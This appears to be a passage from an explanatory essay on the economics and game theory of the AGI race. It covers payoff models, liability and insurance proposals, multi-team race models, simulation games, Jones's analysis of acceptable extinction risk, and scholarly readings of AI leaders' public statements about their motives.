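When D is zero, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Hurrying raises its payoff from 49 to 70.4 against a careful rival and from 17.6 to 40 against a hasty one. So both companies hurry and get 40 each, although they would have got 49 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does worse than the companies, because the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 20% and the public doesn't receive the prize in either case.

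When D is 250, there are two stable outcomes. If both companies are careful, neither gains by hurrying, because it would get 40.4 instead of 44. If both are hurrying, neither gains by slowing down alone, because it would get −12.4 instead of −10. A company therefore does better on average by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will be careful too.

The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once D passes 214, but a company still gains by matching a hasty rival until D reaches 280. Above 280, for example when D is 300, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

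Researchers disagree about whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats it as one, while a forum post is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the example, either could be right, depending on how much the racers themselves would lose in a disaster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a series of game models for the research organisation RAND and similarly finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

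### What shareholders stand to lose

Suppose the prize of 100 stands for $500 billion, as in the earlier break-even example. The company would then have a reason to be careful only if a disaster cost it more than $1.07 trillion on top of the lost prize. If its rival were sure to hurry, that threshold would rise to $1.4 trillion.

Limited liability keeps shareholders' losses well below that for most companies. If a company's other assets are worth $200 billion, its shareholders can lose at most $200 billion, even if the disaster does $50 trillion of damage. D is then 40, so the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. A company with a large existing business has more to lose than a start-up, so it has more reason to be cautious. Investors who own shares in the whole economy would lose even more, but that affects the race only if managers take those investors' interests into account.

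Courts can't solve this by ordering bigger payments, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what it owes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. On the example's scale, $20 billion is a D of 4.

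The nuclear industry offers a partial remedy. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophes up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Developers would then pay part of the cost of a disaster in advance through their premiums. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that courts should award punitive damages for smaller harms that tend to accompany uninsurable ones. The paper objects that American courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might be unconstitutional.

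### More teams and more information

In practice, more than two companies are racing, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of such a race.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

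The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing to a rival. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams don't care who wins if e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is better than losing by s × e, so the expected gain from the cut is x × s × e/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by x if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams, so the expected loss is x/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams and the same e and μ, each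 team chooses complete safety.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead. The runner-up could overtake the leader only by taking fewer precautions, and beyond some point it would rather lose than risk a disaster. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

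Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous throughout the table, but it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 8 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

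More information also makes things worse here. A team that doesn't know how close the race is must choose one level of safety for every case. If teams do know, a leader with a rival just behind it cuts its safety drastically. A leader far ahead can't add enough safety to offset those cuts on average, because safety can't go above the maximum of 1.

All the teams lose from this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, gives a formula for the average team's payoff. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the payoff falls from 0.5 when they know nothing to 0.29 when they know everything. A windfall clause, which would commit the winner to sharing extraordinary profits, would help by making it less bad to lose.

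Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on anything, so the finding about information is not a general argument for secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

The model's biggest simplification is to assume a single race with one winner. In the model, a lead as short as those at the frontier would make the leader very careless. But several companies have swapped places and stayed in business, so losing the lead has harmed them much less than the model's higher values of e imply.

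Later work replaces the single contest with many rounds of development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe participants pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that becomes likelier the more often they cut corners. The setback affects only the participant that cut corners, so the model leaves out the harm to everyone else. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race of this general kind. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their decisions. A laboratory game can't show how a board of directors would behave, but this one suggests that competition weakens ordinary caution.

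### Why people who could die would still hurry

Limited liability protects a founder's money but not their life, so a founder's D should be much higher than a shareholder's. Some of these founders say publicly that AI could kill everyone, yet they hurry to build it anyway. This could be rational in several ways.

A founder may think his own haste adds very little danger. In the two-company example, hurrying alone raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 12%. If he thought it raised the chance only to 3%, he would expect to gain 28.6 for one extra percentage point of risk, and he would hurry unless D exceeded 2,860. The founders who see the least risk are the most likely to hurry, so the winner will tend to be someone who has underestimated the danger.

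He may also think that the disaster will happen with or without him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) writes the payoff to the first company that deploys AGI as

(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Here V is the value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the second-place company, π is the chance that the AGI is aligned (does what its builders intend), D is the damage if it isn't, and I is the investment. Suppose V is 100, D is 250, and S and I are zero. Deploying is then better than a world without AGI only if π is above 71%. But if a rival is about to deploy something equally risky, the founder faces the same expected loss, (1 − π) × D, either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival go first at any π above zero. A founder who is convinced that the risk is unavoidable can therefore act just like one who doesn't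 believe in the risk.

Finally, he may want the prize for more than the money. He may want to be the person who built AGI, or he may hope that it will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill him. In either case, V is higher for him than for a shareholder.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

People who call the risk unavoidable usually also claim that it would be worse if a rival built AGI first. That rival could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* singles out China. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument about Google in their private emails. One supporter of the China version, quoted in the post, thinks the first country to get AGI wins because the loser can't build its own in retaliation. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

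The argument for racing requires that a rival would build AGI anyway, that the rival's AGI would be worse, and that whoever builds AGI can control it.

Somebody else would probably try to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American ones, an American company that speeds up to stay ahead of China also speeds China up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. So without a race, a rival might still build AGI, but later.

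Every company claims that its rivals are worse, but if five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. A company that really is safer than its rival can still make the world more dangerous by joining the race. Suppose the rival, left alone, would take its time and have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. In a race, the chance of disaster is 25% if the rival wins and 15% if the newcomer wins. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%, twice what it was with the rival alone. If the newcomer has an 80% chance of winning, the risk is still 17%. The newcomer would have to compare the race with the rival working alone, but the claim that the rival is worse compares only the two companies.

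When people apply "worse" to China, they can also mean either that a Chinese developer would take fewer precautions or that the Chinese government would use AGI to impose its values on others. There is little evidence here for the first claim. The second is a serious worry for anyone who values living in a democracy, but it matters only if the Chinese government could control the AGI.

The weakest premise in the case for racing is that the winner could control superintelligence. Keep the Future Human argues that companies and states really want the power to decide who gets superintelligence and how they use it, and that each expects to be the best holder of that power. The essay also argues that none of them could keep control, in which case it hardly matters who wins. If careful builders can keep control after all, they will probably need time, which a race takes away. Someone who defends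 racing therefore has to believe that control is possible and can be achieved quickly, which is an awkward position for executives who warn that they might lose control.

A better version of the argument is that a careful company could race to build a lead, then use that lead to work on safety at the end. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a leader far ahead of the others takes more precautions. But the plan works only if the lead lasts longer than recent ones have and the leader actually slows down.

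### Can rivals agree to be careful?

In an early paper on this problem, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, begin by noting that companies in other industries also want to be first but don't all sell dangerous products. Drug companies, for example, gain a lot from reaching the market early. Regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum level of safety in such industries, so a company can't gain much by going below it.

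In AI those pressures are weaker. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even the developers struggle to. Much of the harm would fall on third parties. Askell and colleagues also note that a company will probably give too little weight to catastrophes if it can't lose more than it is able to pay.

One proposal is for companies to keep competing on their products while agreeing on a minimum investment in safety. Such an agreement is more likely to hold if the companies trust one another, if they all gain a lot when they are all careful, and if a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much. It also helps if a company gains little by cheating and if they would all suffer badly if they all cheated.

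A fine can remove the advantage of cheating in the two-company example. When D, the loss from a disaster, is zero, a fine of 23 for hurrying makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. With the fine, a company gets 47.4 from hurrying and 49 from care if its rival is careful, or 17 from hurrying and 17.6 from care if its rival hurries. Without the fine, D would have to exceed 280 to have the same effect. The fine can be much smaller because a company that hurries is certain to pay it, whereas a disaster may never happen. But a fine requires someone to detect hurrying, which is hard when nobody agrees on how to measure safety.

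Companies can also police themselves. The American nuclear industry's own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues describe it as more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent, and suggest this may be because a government regulator backs it and can punish offenders. That is a reason to doubt that AI companies could police themselves through promises alone.

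Companies also have more reason to keep their word when they expect to compete again, since rivals could retaliate if they broke it. AI companies compete again with every new model. But very rapid progress towards AGI would make the final stage more like a single game, and a company that expects to win permanently needn't worry about retaliation. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, in which case companies would be under less pressure to cut corners. The industry leaders who called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 were acting on the hope that cooperation could work.

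People have tried this kind of agreement in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to fund, and can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. Teams that reach the most advanced AI roll dice to see whether it is safe.

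No team in these games ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The players running companies told governments that safety was important but put it aside themselves until late in the game. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and somebody usually cheated on them. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, and each had to roll separately for safety. If two systems each have a 10% chance of failing, there is a 19% chance that at least one fails. In this respect the game is harsher than Armstrong's model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

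The games often ended well when players paused development before anyone reached AGI, or when governments cooperated, especially if they began building trust early. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. But when either country fell behind, it sometimes attacked to stop whoever was ahead.

These results are weak evidence about real companies. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so it can't show that real companies would race. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Britain and the United States, so the portrayal of China is mainly a Western guess. Nobody's life or fortune was at stake. The refusal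 to delay is the most interesting result, because at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. They knew the arguments for caution and still deployed, though the point of the game was to win.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considered whether society should accept any risk of extinction for the sake of AI. He imagined a planner who counts everyone's welfare and has to decide how long to run a powerful AI. In his first example, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk each year of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration.

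The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. Economists measure this with a number for risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At γ = 2 or more, a person's wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much they consume.

Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. That multiple rises as consumption grows, and the planner should keep the AI running until it reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10%/1% = 10. At γ = 1 the multiple rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of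 extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner shouldn't start at all, at either value of γ.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, at the moment it adopts the AI. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
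| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk at γ = 2 or 3, because people who are already well off gain little from more. Living longer raises the acceptable risk much more, as the last column shows by assuming that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between these results. With infinite consumption and γ = 3, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 27% to 91% if it does.

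These figures also suggest that people will disagree about the gamble even when they agree about the odds. The poor gain more from extra consumption than the rich do, so they have more reason to take the risk. A billionaire founder has almost nothing to gain from consuming more, but he could rationally accept a high risk if he expected AI to extend his life.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risks. He also compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and notes that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. In the two-company example, a 20% risk would be acceptable at γ = 2 if AI halved the death rate, but that doesn't justify the race, because the same companies could have built AGI with a 2% risk.

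The remaining argument for haste is that people die while they wait. On Jones's figures, if an AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay means that about 0.5% of people die who would otherwise have lived. If the delay cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 2%, these extra deaths take roughly 36 years to offset the 18-point reduction in risk. For a person with a 2% chance of dying each year, waiting means forgoing a 1-point cut in that chance, so they would accept a delay of about 18 years.

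## What leaders say in public, and how scholars read it

The people who decide how fast to build AGI mostly give four reasons for wanting it in their essays and interviews: it would make everyone richer, it would cure diseases, a responsible company should build it first, and a democratic country should have it first.

### The reasons they give

Altman talks most about abundance. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could help by "turbocharging the global economy", and in February 2025 Altman predicted that the price of many goods would "eventually fall dramatically". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) quotes both statements in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Musk imagines a "universal high income" once machines do all the jobs. He told a conference in May 2024 that the remaining question would be "one of meaning", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t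 concerned with the AI endgame*.

Hassabis prefers to talk about science. In June 2025 he said AGI could solve "root-node problems", whose solutions unlock many others, such as curing terrible diseases, lengthening lives and finding new sources of energy. After that, he said, people would travel to the stars and "colonize the galaxy". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also puts medicine first, and expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

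In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals, and contrasted it with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, a year after he had argued for open release.

Abundance and cures are reasons for somebody to build AGI, but they don't explain why it should be OpenAI rather than Google. The only reason they give for hurrying is that people die while they wait. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that if someone slows AI down, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He left out the deaths that haste might cause, which on Jones's figures can justify years of delay.

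The other two reasons are about who should win. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", which implied that OpenAI would build it correctly. Amodei made the case for nations in his 2024 essay, arguing that democracies should gain a lead by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. These are the reasons that justify racing, and they also flatter the speaker most.

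### How the emphasis moved

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company described a system with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence and was "here for the glorious future", but he also said that year that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2024 he asked what people would do with their abundance.

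Someone can believe both that AGI is dangerous and that it will bring abundance. But Altman's emphasis shifted from danger toward benefits as OpenAI went from having nothing to sell to having customers. He may have been adjusting his pitch, or become less frightened after OpenAI released several models without a catastrophe.

Altman began backing away from the word AGI before he said in August 2025 that it was not a useful term. In January he told Bloomberg that it had "become a very sloppy term" and that he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He has also suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, changed his tone even faster. In April 2025 he predicted AGI within three to five years, and by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

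Observers explained the retreat in opposite ways. The market strategist Shay Boloor told Fortune (2025) that it was "very healthy", because markets reward execution over talk of superintelligence "someday". Max Tegmark called it a way to "steer clear of regulation" while building ever more powerful models, according to enlightenedspectator, a newsletter that relays Fortune's reporting. A change of wording would help companies more against public pressure than against the law, since the American executive order of 2023, now revoked, imposed its heaviest duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, whatever their makers called them. Several of the leaders now say "superintelligence" instead, so they have given up the word more than the goal.

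One episode is evidence against the idea that Altman simply promotes AGI whenever money is at stake. In January 2025, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved it. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reports that Altman publicly told people to calm down. He did so a day before he announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House. A cynic could answer that he was protecting himself from having to explain a disappointment later.

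### AGI in place of a business model

The journalist Brian Merchant makes the most detailed case that AGI is a sales device in *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. He begins with a public interview in spring 2019, in which Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman said that it had never made any revenue and had "no idea" how it might. He had given investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he told them, "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen."

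Merchant then compares the wording of OpenAI's announcements with the timing of its deals, restructurings and scandals. The 2015 launch post used the phrase "human-level AI". The April 2018 charter put AGI at the centre of the mission, two months after OpenAI announced Musk's departure and while its leaders were seeking billions of dollars to buy compute. The term first appeared in a headline in July 2019, with Microsoft's initial investment. In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a safety committee and a new model on "our path to AGI". Two months later, as businesses were starting to ask what they got for their money, it introduced the five levels.

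He concludes from this that OpenAI talked about AGI most at turning points in its fundraising and when it wanted to remind the press of the stakes. The story attracted researchers and investors, and it implied to managers that the software they were buying might one day replace their staff.

The pattern is suggestive, but one case in Merchant's own timeline fits it poorly. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, by far the largest deal up to then, the announcement didn't mention AGI. Merchant argues that ChatGPT was already getting all the attention OpenAI needed. He may be right, but his theory is hard to refute if AGI talk counts as evidence for it and the absence of such talk can also be explained. A proper test would compare how often OpenAI used the term in months when it was and wasn't raising money. Even a clear difference could have an innocent explanation, because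 any organisation with a mission, such as a charity, describes it when asking for funds.

Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman's 2019 answer was earnest. He accepts that many people at OpenAI believe in the risks, but calls their beliefs immaterial because the risks work as marketing anyway. His claim is about what AGI talk does for the company, which leaves open why Altman wanted AGI.

The remark is more damaging as evidence about whether the goal was rational. In 2019 OpenAI had no profit from products to offset the cost of pursuing AGI and no plan to make any, so its investors were betting entirely on the chance of AGI and on how much of its value they could keep. OpenAI has since found products that people pay for, so the 2019 answer no longer describes the company well.

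### A goal that is hard to check

The AI Now Institute went further in a 2025 chapter on what it calls the mythology of AGI, describing it as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Schmidt's response to complaints about data centres' energy use. He said people weren't organised to solve climate change, so it was better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. Anyone who expects AGI to fix everything can use the same argument to justify any harm from building it. The chapter argues persuasively that this reasoning is mistaken, though people can make the mistake sincerely.

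The chapter also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a programme on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. Officials hoped for new military abilities, feared that Japan would dominate AI, and relied on more computing power and data to achieve their aims, but the programme failed. The comparison is a warning about pursuing AGI, but it also weakens the theory that investors' greed produces such promises about AI, because the officials who made them owned no shares in the result.

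The chapter cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, to show that AGI isn't near. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was reasonable to cite at the time, but it predates all the models of 2026. It also concerns whether the leaders are right, not whether they mean what they say.

Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, calls the promises "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check it now and investors can go on believing it for years. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts leaders' statements into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy,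 rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that in each case vagueness lets promoters tell a story that suits them, and that venture capitalists reward them for it.

The paper interprets leaders' statements more than it tests them. It doesn't state a rule for choosing which statements to include, and the author used ChatGPT to find some of the material. It also dates the open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, though the letter came out in March. And it claims that leaders' forecasts often shift with funding cycles, but doesn't compare the forecasts with any funding rounds.

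In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), O'Sullivan says that forecasts have put AGI five to 20 years away for decades, with the predicted date slipping as time passes. In O'Sullivan's account, that window is near enough to justify spending now and too far off for anyone to be held to account. Some of the forecasts that these critics quote can be used to check this claim.

| Who | When they said it | Forecast | Years ahead |
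|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 17 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | 5 to 11 (2,000 to 4,000 days) |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | 2 at the earliest |
| Schmidt | April 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 3 to 5 |
| Hassabis | June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | 5 |

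Legg, a DeepMind founder, forecast AGI in 17 years. Fourteen years later, his co-founder Hassabis gave a date only two years later than Legg's, so the wait had shrunk to about five years. Had it stayed at 17, Hassabis would have said 2042. The two may not mean the same thing by AGI, and a steady forecast can still be wrong. O'Sullivan has a stronger case about the field's earlier history, since leading researchers in the 1960s and 1970s also promised human-level machines within a generation. But Legg and Hassabis gave specific dates, which are now close enough to embarrass them if they prove wrong.

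Some researchers object to AGI as a goal without accusing anyone of bad faith. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the focus on AGI makes researchers choose their goals badly. They say the shared term hides that researchers want different things. They also argue that vague goals lead to weak experiments, because nobody can test a claim about "general" intelligence until someone specifies which tasks count. They describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts an aim because of money or luck, and give OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value as an example. They propose many specific goals instead, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people the technology affects.

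Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer the objection that researchers could simply define AGI better. They admit that this might work, and some researchers have tried it, for instance with levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, and they want to avoid that.

One of the paper's examples is that for decades most of the field neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's models, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. That is a good argument for backing several approaches, but AGI could be one of them. The paper is also about what serves science and society, and a goal too vague for a good experiment can still suit a company, because investors, customers and recruits can each read into it what they want.

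### Ideology, profit or curiosity

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see seven ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI and call them TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these share the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biology and fill the universe with valuable lives. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as the answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. In the paper, they trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be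 tested for safety.

The influence of these ideas is easy to document. O'Sullivan traces them from online discussions among self-described rationalists to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended to his followers, and then to the effective altruists who paid for much of the research on AI risk. It is harder to show that the ideas motivate people to pursue AGI. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists too, but that doesn't explain why someone becomes a statistician today. People who hold these beliefs don't even agree on whether to build AGI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known rationalists, wants to shut the whole effort down.

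In a note on the paper, Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the claim is about what drives the race as a whole. This version is fairer, but it can explain the choices of an engineer who has never heard of cosmism only through the founders and funders who hired her.

Writers even disagree about who coined the term "artificial general intelligence". Belsunces Gonçalves credits it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin in 2007 and emphasizes Goertzel's politics, which are close to anarchism. Merchant traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who has said that he wanted to mark a milestone with consequences for international security. If Gubrud was first, the term started out closer to a warning than to a utopian vision, though neither origin is evidence of what Altman wants.

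O'Sullivan's own answer is money: "that is really what all this is about — profit". His main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Altman came back. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". But the week is clearer evidence of who had power than of what people wanted. The employees may have acted from loyalty, self-interest or a belief that Altman was the best person to build AGI. The directors who fired the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups can't have been trying to maximise its profit.

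Geoffrey Hinton also blames profit, but he distinguishes the companies' owners from their researchers. He told Fortune in 2025 that "short-term profits" drive the owners, while curiosity drives the researchers. The researchers have "little goals", he said, such as getting a computer to recognise an image or make a convincing video, and don't begin by asking what the future of humanity should be. Hinton puts the chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so he regards the danger as real, not as a cover story, and thinks the owners give it too little attention.

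He deserves to be believed about researchers, since he was one for decades and spent ten years at Google. His view of them also fits Globaia's point that much of the workforce has no grand ideology. His view of owners is a guess, like everyone else's, and "short-term" is an odd description of OpenAI in 2019, which had no revenue and no idea where any would come from. The description fits Google better. According to Merchant, Google held back a chatbot partly for fear of bad publicity, then declared a "code red" and rushed one out after ChatGPT became popular.

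### From words to motives

The best public evidence that these leaders are sincere comes from their early statements. Legg made his forecast in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, when AI was a poor way to get rich quickly. By one count that Merchant cites, investors put only $45 million into AI companies in 2010. Musk gave his warning in 2014, and Altman published his in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech*, the newsletter writer Ben Thompson asked Altman for his personal motive and suggested ambition. Altman replied that he had held the same belief about AGI before OpenAI, at its founding and ever since. He did describe AGI as important in his 2015 post, although he stressed the threat.

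None of the three was disinterested. Legg already had a company to promote. Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind and, on Merchant's reading, envied Google's lead in AI. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Still, the timing rules out the theory that they made up their beliefs about AGI to sell the products that came later. It doesn't rule out that a sincere belief has since become convenient, and that they examine it less carefully because they would now lose so much by giving it up.

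Religious language is much weaker evidence, because people with opposite aims use it. Belsunces Gonçalves lists investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" among the quasi-divine descriptions of AGI, but Hogarth was warning that such AI might destroy the human race. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, gives the claim that Google is "creating God" as an example of hype, but the executive who made it had already left the company. Zuckerberg used nearly the same words to mock his competitors. Someone might call AI a god out of awe or fear, or to raise money or insult a rival, so the word alone doesn't identify the motive.

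Belsunces Gonçalves also compares the shared belief in AGI to a faith, because it guides investment without delivering tangible progress. But investors in any technology that doesn't exist yet have to believe in something they can't see. The same paper classes nuclear fusion and quantum computing as deep hype, and few people would call fusion research a faith.

Fundraising speeches are weak evidence of a leader's motives because sincere and cynical leaders are both likely to make grand claims about AGI when they need money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cynical leader has an 80% chance of making such claims before a funding round and a sincere one has a 60% chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two types are equally likely should respond to the claims by raising the probability that the leader is cynical only from 50% to 57%. A statement that one type is much more likely to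 make would be stronger evidence. If a sincere leader had a 50% chance of worrying about AGI in a private letter and a cynical one only 10%, such a letter would raise the probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 83%.

Leach studied all six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She began by listing who was invited. Because she analysed the complete set, she can say that the speakers were overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She can also identify the stories about AI that industry representatives told to argue for particular rules, but the transcripts cannot show whether they believed those stories.

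A belief that helps raise money can still be true and sincerely held. John McCarthy admitted in 1973 that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" when "we were trying to get money for a summer study". The name was a marketing device, but McCarthy was also a scientist who wanted to build what it described.

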